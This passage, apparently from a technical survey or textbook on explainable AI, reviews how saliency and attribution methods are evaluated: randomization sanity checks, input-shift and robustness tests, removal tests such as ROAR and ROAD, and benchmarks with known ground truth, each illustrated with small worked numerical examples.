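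In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests. In the first, they replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers and compared the maps for the same image before and after. They started at the output layer and worked back towards the pixels, so each step destroyed more of what the network had learned. They also randomized single layers while leaving the others intact. They ran the test on Inception v3, a large photograph classifier that they randomized in 17 steps, and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

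The second test trains a new network on shuffled labels until it has memorized more than 95 percent of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. If its saliency map looks like that of a network trained on the correct labels, the method reveals nothing about the relationship between images and labels.

Maps were compared using rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images. The edges in the maps were also compared.

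Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps didn't change however many layers were randomized, and after training on shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. The result for the weights was overstated. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that a bug in the code had kept these maps identical when the early layers were randomized. In that paper's own tests, Guided Backpropagation's maps still did not depend on the last layer, which determines the prediction.

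When integrated gradients and gradient times input were tested on Inception v3, the outline of a bird remained visible after several randomization steps, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost immediately. To see how this can happen, suppose an image has the pixel values (0, 0, 1, 1), and the gradient is (3, −1, 2, −4) before randomization and (−2, 5, −3, 1) after it. Gradient times input gives (0, 0, 2, −4) and (0, 0, −3, 1). Both maps highlight the last two pixels, because the other two are black. The rank correlation between the maps is 0.78 for the absolute scores and −1 for the signed ones.

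Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which never uses the model. Its output looked strikingly similar to the maps from some attribution methods, so a map that looks sensible may contain no information about the model.

### Why Guided Backpropagation barely changes

In a network with random weights, Guided Backpropagation approximately reproduces the photograph. Nie and colleagues extended this finding to a trained network, VGG-16. Its first layer responds mainly to edges, so the rectifiers remove most patches without edges, and later convolutional layers remove more. The remaining patches reach the first fully connected layer, where each unit receives input from the whole image. The weights into two of these units had nearly the same distribution, so the researchers concluded that the maps for different units are nearly identical. Guided Backpropagation adds these maps using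 only positive weights, so it produces roughly the same picture for every class.

Two experiments support this account. When Nie and colleagues randomized only the fully connected layers, the map stayed almost the same as in the fully trained network. They also altered a panda photograph very slightly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed substantially, while the Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet maps hardly changed.

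### Relevance rules that lose the class

Several rules for layer-wise relevance propagation fail for a different reason. The z⁺ rule passes relevance back only along positive contributions. Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes three quarters of its relevance to one unit below and one quarter to the other. If the output layer puts all the relevance on the first unit, the relevance develops as follows:

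(1, 0) → (0.75, 0.25) → (0.625, 0.375) → …

After ten layers, starting with all the relevance on the first unit gives (0.5005, 0.4995), and starting with all of it on the second gives (0.4995, 0.5005), which is practically the same map.

Each layer mixes the relevance using shares that are never negative, so the possible results lie closer together after every step. The product of the layers' matrices approaches rank 1, so every starting vector comes out close to a multiple of the same vector. This vector still depends on the image, because the shares depend on how strongly each unit responds to it, but it hardly depends on the class or on the later layers. Sixt and colleagues proved the convergence to rank 1 for products of non-negative matrices under mild conditions.

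They measured the effect on 200 images and three networks by starting the backward pass with two random vectors and computing the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction. All the methods that modify backpropagation reached at least 0.99, except the basic relevance rule and DeepLIFT. With the z⁺ rule, the median exceeded 0.999999 even in a six-layer network. The maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in one photograph were almost identical.

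Negative relevance can prevent this convergence. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative contributions influence each other during the backward pass, and when Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. Some users apply the basic rule in the last layers and a converging rule in the rest. In VGG-16, the later layers could then change the brightness of whole regions of the saliency map but not the details within them. In ResNet-50, another image network, this combination did not prevent the convergence.

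PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which correct for suppressors in individual units, also converged. The evidence that PatternAttribution converges is experimental and comes from a single set of patterns. For PatternNet, Sixt and colleagues note that convergence might be desirable, because the method is meant to recover the signal's direction. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a theory with weaker assumptions that also covers Guided Backpropagation, to which the argument about non-negative matrices does not apply.

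### Objections to the randomization tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task can decide the result of a sanity check. For example, a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. Trained and untrained networks may both respond mainly to it, so even a good saliency method could give them similar maps.

They therefore designed tasks in which the maps should differ. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the object from the first group of categories determined the label. A network trained to about 77 percent accuracy on this task gave maps that highlighted only the espresso. An untrained network and one trained only on ordinary photographs gave maps that highlighted both objects. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both showed this difference, so both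 passed the revised test.

The experiment shows that Guided Backpropagation can respond to training, but not that its maps respond to the later layers or to the class, since training on the new task may have changed the early layers too. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the revised test may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, object to using the test to rank methods. Their paper, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, starts with the similarity measure. One factor of the SSIM is

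(2 × Cov(A, B) + C) / (Var(A) + Var(B) + C)

where A and B are matching patches of the two maps and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8, this factor is about 0.8. If both maps are random noise, the covariance is around zero and so is the factor. A method that ignored the model and drew new noise each time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Plain gradients may owe part of their good results to their own noise.

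Binder and colleagues also argue that randomizing a network from the top leaves much of it intact. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can make the output depend on it, so the lake should have low saliency scores both before and after. Units that respond strongly also tend to remain important. Suppose one group of units responds ten times as strongly as another group of the same size. With random weights, if the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group has only about a 3 percent chance of contributing more. Skip connections, which some networks have, also carry signals past a layer unchanged. After Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of such a network, its class scores were still clearly correlated with the original ones.

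In a comparison by Binder and colleagues, Guided Backpropagation did poorly under randomization but better than plain gradients and integrated gradients at finding patches whose blurring lowered the class probability. They recommend using randomization only to detect whether a map changes at all. They also suggest excluding features to which the early layers don't respond and the part of the map that passes through skip connections, but acknowledge that these refinements are hard to define for networks in general.

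These objections explain why maps may stay similar after randomization, but not why the maps for the cat and the spaniel are the same, because that comparison changes only the class and leaves the network intact.

Researchers still use the original procedure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomized the layers of a new type of image classifier, found low similarity between the maps before and after, and took this as evidence that the maps highlight the regions the model uses. Random noise would also have produced low similarity, so the result supports only the weaker conclusion that the maps depend on the weights.

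### Shifting the input

Kindermans and colleagues designed a test in which the map should stay the same. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, they add a constant to every input and adjust the network so that its outputs do not change. The simplest case has one feature:

f(x) = 2x at x = 1

g(x) = 2x − 20 at x = 11

The second model receives every input with 10 added and subtracts 20 after multiplying by 2 to compensate. Both models output 2 and have a gradient of 2, but gradient times input gives 1 × 2 = 2 for the first model and 11 × 2 = 22 for the second.

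Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also gives scores of 2 and 22, but both scores are 2 if the baseline moves with the data, from 0 to 10. For integrated gradients, the test therefore detects a baseline that no longer represents the same point in the data.

Changing the units has the opposite effect. Suppose a third model receives the first model's input in thousandths. It computes 0.002x, so at x = 1,000 it also outputs 2. Gradient times input is still 2, but the gradient falls from 2 to 0.002. Plain gradients therefore pass the test when the input is shifted and fail it when the input is rescaled, while gradient times input does the reverse.

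### Manipulating a map

An attacker can change a map while leaving the output almost unchanged. Take a model that outputs the larger of two features:

| Input | Output | Gradient | Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | Shapley values, baseline of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.001, 1) | 1.001 | (1, 0) | (1.001, 0) | (0.501, 0.5) |
| (1, 1.001) | 1.001 | (0, 1) | (0, 1.001) | (0.5, 0.501) |

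Changing each feature by 0.001 reverses the first two maps completely. A deep network has many points where a rectifier switches on or off, and an attacker can search for a small change to the image that alters the map as much as possible without altering the predicted class. Adebayo and colleagues cite attacks on saliency methods by Ghorbani and colleagues. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) cites work by Dombrowski and colleagues in which changes too small for people to see altered the maps.

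The attacker may also be the model's developer. Sixt and colleagues report that Slack and colleagues built a biased classifier that can hide its bias from LIME and SHAP. The simplest way to hide bias is to use a proxy. Suppose half of all loan applicants belong to group B, and a second feature, such as a district code, is always 1 for group B and 0 for everyone else. A model that rejects applicants in group B and a model that rejects applicants with district code 1 make the same decisions about every real applicant. But for an applicant in group B, marginal SHAP gives group membership a score of −0.5 in the first model and 0 in the second.

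### Measuring robustness

Researchers often measure robustness by comparing an input's map with those of nearby inputs that have the same predicted class. One common metric is the largest distance between the maps:

sensitivity = max ‖map(x) − map(x′)‖ over nearby inputs x′

Other metrics count how many of the top-scoring features two maps share, or compute their rank correlation.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that these metrics blame the attribution method for weaknesses of the network. If a small change to the input changes the output a great deal, the map ought to change as well. In one of their examples, random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel caused misclassification in about half of the altered images, and increasing the limit to 0.06 raised the share to 85 percent. Their own metric compares x only with inputs x̃ for which both of these hold:

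|score(x) − score(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x̃‖ ≤ ρ

The score is the predicted class's score, and the user chooses the limits δ and ρ. The metric is the average distance between the maps. Kiourti and colleagues find suitable inputs by training a separate image generator for each original image.

The first condition removes cases where the output changes a lot, but the experiments used a large δ, which makes it less strict. Even a small δ would not remove every legitimate change in the map. In the example where the model outputs the larger of two features, two nearly identical inputs give the same output, but the gradient correctly reverses because the output now responds to the other feature. A low robustness score may therefore reflect the model's real behaviour. A method could also get a perfect score by returning the same map for every image.

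### Disagreement between methods

According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on the same predictions across four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between methods, which they called the disagreement problem.

Saliency methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. For the bank's applicant, sensitivity and contribution rank income and missed payments in opposite orders, with savings last in both. Both rankings are correct, but their rank correlation is only 0.5. High agreement is also not independent confirmation, because several methods reduce to the same calculation in rectifier networks without biases.

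### A suppressor that passes

A method can pass all these tests and still give a suppressor a large score. In the correlated-noise example, the model is 0.703x₁ − 0.711x₂, so the gradient for the suppressor, x₂, is −0.711. Adebayo and colleagues note that the gradient of a linear model passes their test. The gradient would also change if the labels were shuffled, since neither feature would then help and the best weights would be zero. The table compares the gradient with the pattern.

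| Case | Gradient | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and input | (0.703, −0.711) | (1.42, 0) |
| Both weights replaced by 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.39, 0.61) |
| Small change to the input | (0.703, −0.711) | (1.42, 0) |
| 10 added to both features and the model adjusted | (0.703, −0.711) | (1.42, 0) |

The gradient map and the pattern map both change when the weights change and stay the same otherwise, so these tests give no reason to prefer one to the other. But the suppressor gets a larger score than the other feature in the gradient map and a score of zero in the pattern map.

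## Faithfulness tests that remove features

Removal tests are the usual way to measure faithfulness, the degree to which a saliency map reflects what the model computes. They involve deleting features and running the model again to check whether the map ranks the wrong features first. A map can have this error even if it changes whenever the model changes.

### From a ranking to a curve

The basic procedure, pixel flipping, goes back to Bach and colleagues and to Samek and colleagues. It has four steps:

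1. Rank the features by their attribution scores.
2. Replace the highest-ranked feature with a fill value, such as black or the average colour.
3. Run the model and record its output for the class in question.
4. Repeat with the next feature until none are left, and plot the output against the share of features removed.

Suppose an image has four patches, showing an ear, a nose, grass and sky. A model's probability for "dog" starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.4 if the ear is visible, 0.3 if the nose is visible and 0.1 if the grass is visible. The sky has no effect. Map A ranks the patches ear, nose, grass, sky. Map B ranks them grass, ear, sky, nose.

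| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| Map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.525 |

The area is the average height of the curve when straight lines join the points. A smaller area is better, because removing the most important patches first should make the output fall quickly. Only the order of the scores affects the result, so a map that gave the ear a score of 100 and the nose a score of 3 could have the same area as map A.

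Petsiuk and colleagues call this the deletion curve and pair it with insertion, which starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked features first. A larger area under the insertion curve is better. With a blank start, map A gets 0.675 and map B gets 0.475. Other researchers remove the least important features first and expect the output to stay high for as long as possible.

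Sarpong and Commey describe two measures by DeYoung and colleagues that use a single cut instead of a curve. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output after removing the top features, and sufficiency is the drop after removing everything else. A faithful map should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. For the top two patches, map A has a comprehensiveness of 0.7 and a sufficiency of 0.1, while map B has 0.5 and 0.3.

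### Inputs the model has never seen

Like the removal-based attribution methods, these tests run the model on images with holes, which are unlike its training data. If the output falls, the cause may be the loss of important information or the holes themselves.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. This reduced the accuracy of a network trained on normal photographs from 76.68 to 0.5 percent. But a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent, so most of the information was still there.

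The arrangement of the removed pixels also affects the output. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compared attribution methods with random masking and concluded that the output falls partly because informative pixels disappear and partly because the removal leaves pixels isolated. A method that scatters its high scores can therefore do well in pixel flipping because it isolates pixels rather than because it finds informative ones.

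The same flaw affects comparisons between models. Arrighi and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to networks trained on small photographs with one of two objectives. The average area was 0.37 for the standard objective and 0.27 for one that groups images of the same class together. They acknowledge that the standard network's maps are not necessarily less faithful. The other network may just give more reliable outputs for damaged images.

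### Retraining after each removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain). They compute a saliency map for every training and test image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy. They rate an attribution method more highly when accuracy falls further.

The experiments covered 18 variants of attribution methods on three photo datasets (ImageNet, birds and food), with 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the pixels removed. Each combination was run five times, which meant training 1,350 networks. The experiments also included random rankings and an edge filter, neither of which uses the model.

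Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than random rankings at every level of removal, and no better than the edge filter. Averaging over noisy copies with SmoothGrad did not help. Squaring the scores before averaging them did far better than random, as did VarGrad, which uses the variance of the noisy maps instead of their mean.

Squaring the scores of a single map made the three basic methods perform slightly better than random. Since squaring does not change the order of positive scores, the gain probably came from moving strongly negative scores from the bottom of the ranking to the top. The poor result may therefore be partly due to how the test ranked signed scores.

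ROAR also tests a different network from the one that produced the map. If a dog's two ears carry the same information and the original network used only the left one, a network retrained without the left ear can learn to use the right one. Its accuracy then stays the same even though the map was correct. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and measure accuracy at several levels of removal because they expect it to fall suddenly once the last redundant feature is gone.

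### What the shape of the mask gives away

Retraining creates another problem. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map highlights the object, so ROAR covers it with grey. The new network can then use the position of the grey area to classify the image, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, call this class information leakage. They describe it with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image, then

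I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test is meant to measure. The second term is the information in the mask, and the third is the information the mask would add to the altered image. With a grey fill, anyone can recover the mask from the image, so the third term is zero and the mask's information counts in full.

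To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained networks on masks alone, with no pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, masks from a smoothed version of integrated gradients gave almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for the complete images. A random mask contains no information about the class, so leakage could partly explain why real maps did worse than random rankings in ROAR.

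Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the removed pixels hard to detect. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours, weighting each of the four direct neighbours by 1/6 and each of the four diagonal ones by 1/12. If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones all 0.3, the pixel becomes 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot learn to recognise the averages.

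Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods with both kinds of fill. When they used a fixed colour and retrained the model, the ranking from removing the most important pixels first was uncorrelated (−0.01) with the ranking from removing the least important first. One method was the worst of four in the first order and the best in the second. With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining were also similar (correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders), so ROAD leaves retraining out. Evaluating one method this way took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

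Agreement between two versions of a test removes one reason for doubt, but it does not show that either is correct. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that ROAD is also limited to images, because it averages neighbouring values, which makes no sense for the columns of a table. Researchers still use ROAD, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds it to its deletion and insertion tests because of leakage.

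### Patch size and blur

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that ROAR favours maps with large connected areas. They removed parts of bird photographs at random, either as scattered pixels or as one rectangle, and retrained the network each time. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
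| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither mask depends on the network or the content of the photograph, but the rectangle looks like a much better attribution method. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so a network can fill in scattered gaps, while a rectangle may hide the whole bird.

Blurring a map should therefore improve its score, and it usually does. Song and colleagues compared blurred and original maps across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal. Blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78, although some of the differences were small. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported that smoothing its own method's maps brought their ROAR result level with those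 of the two best methods in its comparison.

*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) tested eight attribution methods on six network designs and four datasets and found that the ranking of methods often changed between these settings. The ranking was stable only across different stages of the same training run.

### A breast MRI case study

Poolpol and colleagues examined the choice of fill value on a medical task. Their model classifies MRI scans of single breasts as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. It is a transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and uses attention weights to control how much information each patch receives from the others. They removed patches in steps of 5 percent and tested four ways of doing so:

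- Black: a value 10 standard deviations below the average.
- White: a value 10 standard deviations above it.
- Minimum: the darkest value in the scan.
- Attention masking: excluding the patch from the transformer's attention computation, so that no fill value is necessary.

The table gives the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) for a random ranking and three of the methods. Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights across layers with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients.

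| Method | Black | Minimum | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With a black fill, all the results are close together, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random, but with attention masking it does clearly better than random. Gradient Attention Rollout ranks first with black, Grad-CAM ranks first with the minimum and with white, and the two tie with attention masking. Their 95 percent confidence intervals overlap in every condition, so the study is better evidence that a poor fill hides differences between methods than that it reverses the order of the best two.

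The results also depend on which part of the curve is measured. Over the first 30 percent of removals, Gradient Attention Rollout does slightly better than Grad-CAM (0.110 against 0.117), while Grad-CAM does slightly better at insertion (0.637 against 0.621).

The choice of class had a larger effect. Some methods that use only attention weights produce one map for all classes, while Grad-CAM produces one for each. To compare them fairly, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the class maps of the gradient-based methods. Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, moving it from joint first to last among the methods, though still ahead of random. The averaged maps also used absolute gradients instead of discarding negative values, so averaging over classes may not account for the whole increase.

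Researchers must also decide whether to track the output for the predicted class or the correct one. In this study the model was right for only 57 percent of the test scans, so the two classes differed for the other 43 percent.

### Removing a suppressor

Even a perfect fill value would not settle what a removal test should reward. In the correlated-noise example, setting the suppressor x₂ to its average of zero lowers the model's accuracy from about 96.9 to 86.8 percent. A test that measures importance by the size of this drop therefore counts x₂ as important.

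Wilming and colleagues derive the same result for the squared error. With their formula, removing x₁ raises the error by 1.02 and removing x₂ raises it by 0.25. The increase from removing x₂ is zero only if the noise in the two features is uncorrelated.

The methods for dealing with unfamiliar inputs do not change this. A model retrained without x₂ can use only x₁, so it reaches 86.8 percent at best. Replacing x₂ with the value predicted from x₁ also gives 86.8 percent, because the output then depends only on x₁.

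Retraining can hide the effect of suppressors when other features can replace them. Hooker and colleagues demonstrated ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which 4 carried information about the target. All 16 shared a source of noise, so the other 12 were suppressors. When they removed these 12 first, the accuracy of the original model fell quickly, but the accuracy of retrained models did not fall until they began removing the informative features. Hooker and colleagues concluded that testing without retraining had wrongly given a good score to the worst possible ranking. But the original model did depend on those 12 features. The retrained models could cancel the noise by comparing the 4 informative features with each other.

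The order of removal also matters. Take the earlier extension of the correlated-noise example, where x₃ is the target plus a lot of independent noise. Ranking the features by their weights, after scaling them to the same standard deviation, gives x₁, x₂, x₃. The pattern of the scaled features gives x₁, x₃, x₂. Setting features to zero without retraining gives these accuracies:

| Ranking and order of removal | None removed | One | Two | All |
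|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, most important first | 97.3% | 53.9% | 69.1% | 50% |
| Pattern, most important first | 97.3% | 53.9% | 50% | 50% |
| Weights, least important first | 97.3% | 96.9% | 86.8% | 50% |
| Pattern, least important first | 97.3% | 88.2% | 86.8% | 50% |

When the most important features are removed first, lower accuracy is better, and the pattern scores better than the weights. Once x₁ is gone, x₂ has nothing to cancel and only adds noise, so removing it raises the accuracy from 53.9 to 69.1 percent. When the least important features are removed first, higher accuracy is better, and the weights score better because they keep the suppressor together with x₁. Insertion from a blank input gives the same result because it passes through the same combinations in reverse. The two removal orders can therefore rank the pattern and the weights differently even without mask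 leakage.

One reply is that rewarding the suppressor is correct, because faithfulness concerns what the model uses and this model uses x₂. That is a good answer for someone who wants to know which inputs the model needs. But a removal test cannot settle the earlier dispute over whether attributions should describe the model or the data, because it already assumes they should describe the model.

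### Judging removal by removal

Wilming and colleagues also argue that faithfulness measures are themselves attribution methods. Occlusion computes its scores in the same way, by removing a feature and recording the change. If a deletion test uses the same fill value as occlusion and removes one feature at a time, then by definition no other method can cause a larger fall at the first step.

The infidelity measure shows how far this can go. Its inventors, Yeh and colleagues, compare the change in output that a map predicts with the change that actually occurs:

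infidelity = average over I of (Σ_i I_i × score_i − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Here I is the amount the test subtracts from each feature, and lower infidelity is better. As Sarpong and Commey explain, least squares directly gives the map with the lowest infidelity, so each choice of I defines its own ideal attribution method.

In the earlier OR model, where either feature alone keeps the output at 1, occlusion gives each feature a score of 0, and the Shapley values are 0.5 each. If the test removes one feature at a time, the output never changes, so occlusion has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.25. If the test removes both features together, the output falls by 1, so the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0 and occlusion has an infidelity of 1.

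## Tests on data where the right answer is known

In a ground-truth benchmark, researchers create a dataset where they decide which features carry information about the target, train a model on it, and check whether the attribution maps highlight those features. This can show whether a highlighted feature is related to the target, which removal tests cannot do because they use the model to judge the map.

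### Scoring a map

The ground truth usually divides the pixels into informative and uninformative ones, while a map gives each pixel a number. Most benchmarks ignore the sign of that number. Suppose an image is a row of five pixels and only the first two are informative. Here are three possible maps:

| Map | Scores of pixels 1 to 5 | Precision | Share on informative pixels | Earth mover's score |
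|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.35, 0.25, 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.35, 0.25, 0, 0, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.66 |

Precision is the share of the top k pixels that are informative, where k is the number of informative pixels. Each map has one wrong pixel in its top two, so the maps have the same precision. The share of attribution on informative pixels is calculated from the whole map.

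The earth mover's distance is the least work needed to spread the scores evenly over the informative pixels, where work is the amount moved times the distance. In map C, 0.15 has to move four pixels and 0.25 has to move three, which makes 1.35. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) divides this by the largest distance between any two pixels, here 4, and subtracts the result from 1. Map B does better than map C because its mistake is closer to the informative pixels.

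### Linear images with suppressors

Wilming and colleagues tested attribution methods on images of 8 by 8 pixels, or 64 features. The class determined a pattern in the upper left and lower left corners. A random disturbance, unrelated to the class, affected the upper left and upper right corners together, and correlated noise covered the whole image. A model can use the upper right corner to remove the disturbance from the upper left, so the upper right pixels are suppressors.

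They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them, which were almost perfectly accurate at the highest strength. One of their measures was the probability that a randomly chosen informative pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen uninformative one, which is 0.5 if the scores are random.

| Result with a strong signal | Methods |
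|---|---|
| Nearly perfect | Pattern, FIRM, PatternNet, PatternAttribution |
| Good, but more variable | Correlation |
| Moderate | SHAP, deep Taylor decomposition, layer-wise relevance propagation |
| Poor (about 0.6 for LIME and permutation importance) | LIME, permutation importance, Anchors |

Anchors searches for a small set of features that is enough to preserve the prediction. The SHAP version accounted for correlations between features, but its average map still highlighted the upper right corner. Permutation importance and layer-wise relevance propagation gave that corner much higher scores than the lower left, which contained the signal without the disturbance. When Wilming and colleagues removed the signal from the lower left, so that the disturbance affected every informative pixel, the methods that highlight suppressors did even worse.

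The pattern methods succeeded, as the theory predicts for linear models. Their success also depends on the informative pixels being the same in every image. The PatternNet and PatternAttribution maps for a single image closely matched their average maps and hardly resembled the image.

### T and L shapes

XAI-TRIS extends the test to nonlinear models. Each dataset has 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, containing a T, an L or both, each built from four square blocks. There are four tasks:

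- Linear: one class has a T near the upper left corner, and the other has an L near the lower right.
- Multiplicative: the positions are the same, but the shape scales the background instead of being added to it.
- Moving: the T or L can be anywhere and is rotated at random by multiples of 90 degrees.
- XOR: every image contains both shapes, each either added or subtracted, and the class depends on whether their signs match.

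The background is white noise (in which the pixels are independent), smoothed noise, or a greyscale photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a model can use the pixels beside a shape to estimate the noise underneath it, which makes those pixels suppressors. The accuracies suggest that models benefit from these suppressors. In the linear task, the linear model reached 89.7 percent accuracy on white noise with a shape weight of 0.03, and 100 percent on smoothed noise with a weight of only 0.02.

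Clark and colleagues applied sixteen attribution methods to a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. They used the linear model only for the linear task. As controls, they scored four maps made without any model: the outputs of two edge filters (Sobel and Laplace), random numbers, and the image itself.

No method was best everywhere, and most did worse with smoothed noise than with white noise. The Laplace filter outperformed nearly all of the attribution methods in the moving and XOR tasks with smoothed noise, and all of them for the fully connected network in the moving task. The earth mover's score does not favour edge filters in general, since Clark and colleagues found that a map of only a shape's outline scored worse than a map of only part of the shape.

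PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well in the linear task and in the XOR task with the fully connected network, but poorly when the shapes moved. LIME failed in all four tasks, though it did better on a smaller version with 8 by 8 pixels.

Two similarly accurate models could also have maps of very different quality. In the moving task with smoothed noise, the convolutional network had clearly better maps than the fully connected network, though their accuracies were 100 percent and 99.5 percent.

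In the XOR task, each shape is added in half of the images of either class and subtracted in the other half, so no single pixel reveals the class. As in the two-coin example, the pixels are informative only in combination. This conflicts with the task's ground truth, because Clark and colleagues say that the informative pixels are those with a statistical dependence on the target. A method that strictly followed the statistical association property would therefore fail this task.

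### Brain lesions and ocean temperatures

Inserting artificial lesions into brain scans gives images with realistic anatomy and a known answer. In the PatternLocal experiments, the edge filters that did so well on the shapes put all of their highest scores outside the lesions, presumably because a brain has many edges unrelated to lesions.

Mamalakis (2021) introduced a geoscience benchmark in which the target is a sum of curves, one for each cell of a map, so the true contribution of a cell is the value of its curve. Plain gradients had almost no correlation with these contributions, as expected of a method that measures sensitivity.

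This ground truth describes the formula that produces the target, while Wilming and colleagues' ground truth describes which features are informative on their own. For the model x₁ − x₂, integrated gradients gives exactly the true contributions, so it would score perfectly if those were the ground truth. If x₂ is a suppressor, the same map fails Wilming and colleagues' test because it attributes importance to x₂, which is not informative on its own.

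In *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) used the sum-of-curves design to study correlation. They generated artificial maps of sea surface temperature with 460 ocean cells, using nine increasing levels of correlation between cells and four dataset sizes. For each combination of level and size, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights, 360 in total.

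Stronger correlation made the agreement between the maps and the true contributions vary much more, but did not lower it on average. With a million training examples, the maps were nearly perfect at every level of correlation. Removal tests gave similar results throughout, so Krell and colleagues concluded that the maps still described the networks and that the networks had learned different functions. When neighbouring cells are almost identical, a network can use one in place of another without losing accuracy. Summing the scores over 2-by-2 blocks of cells brought the maps much closer to the truth, which fits this explanation.

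A user with real data does not know the true contributions, but can train several networks and compare their maps. Krell and colleagues found that maps that agreed more with each other were also closer to the true contributions. But this check would not detect a suppressor. In the correlated-noise example, all well-trained linear models have nearly the same weights, so their gradient maps would all give the suppressor a large score.

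*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that a model restricted to the features with the highest attribution scores can stay accurate without reflecting the correct mechanism, particularly if the discarded features are correlated with the ones it keeps.

### Planting a shortcut

Many people use attribution maps to find out whether a model relies on a shortcut, such as a hospital's watermark on an X-ray. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, tested whether the maps can do this by planting shortcuts in photographs of birds. They first assigned the labels at random, so that the network could not predict them by recognising the birds. Then they added a cue, such as a watermark, to every image with a positive label. A network that does much better than chance on new images must therefore use the cue.

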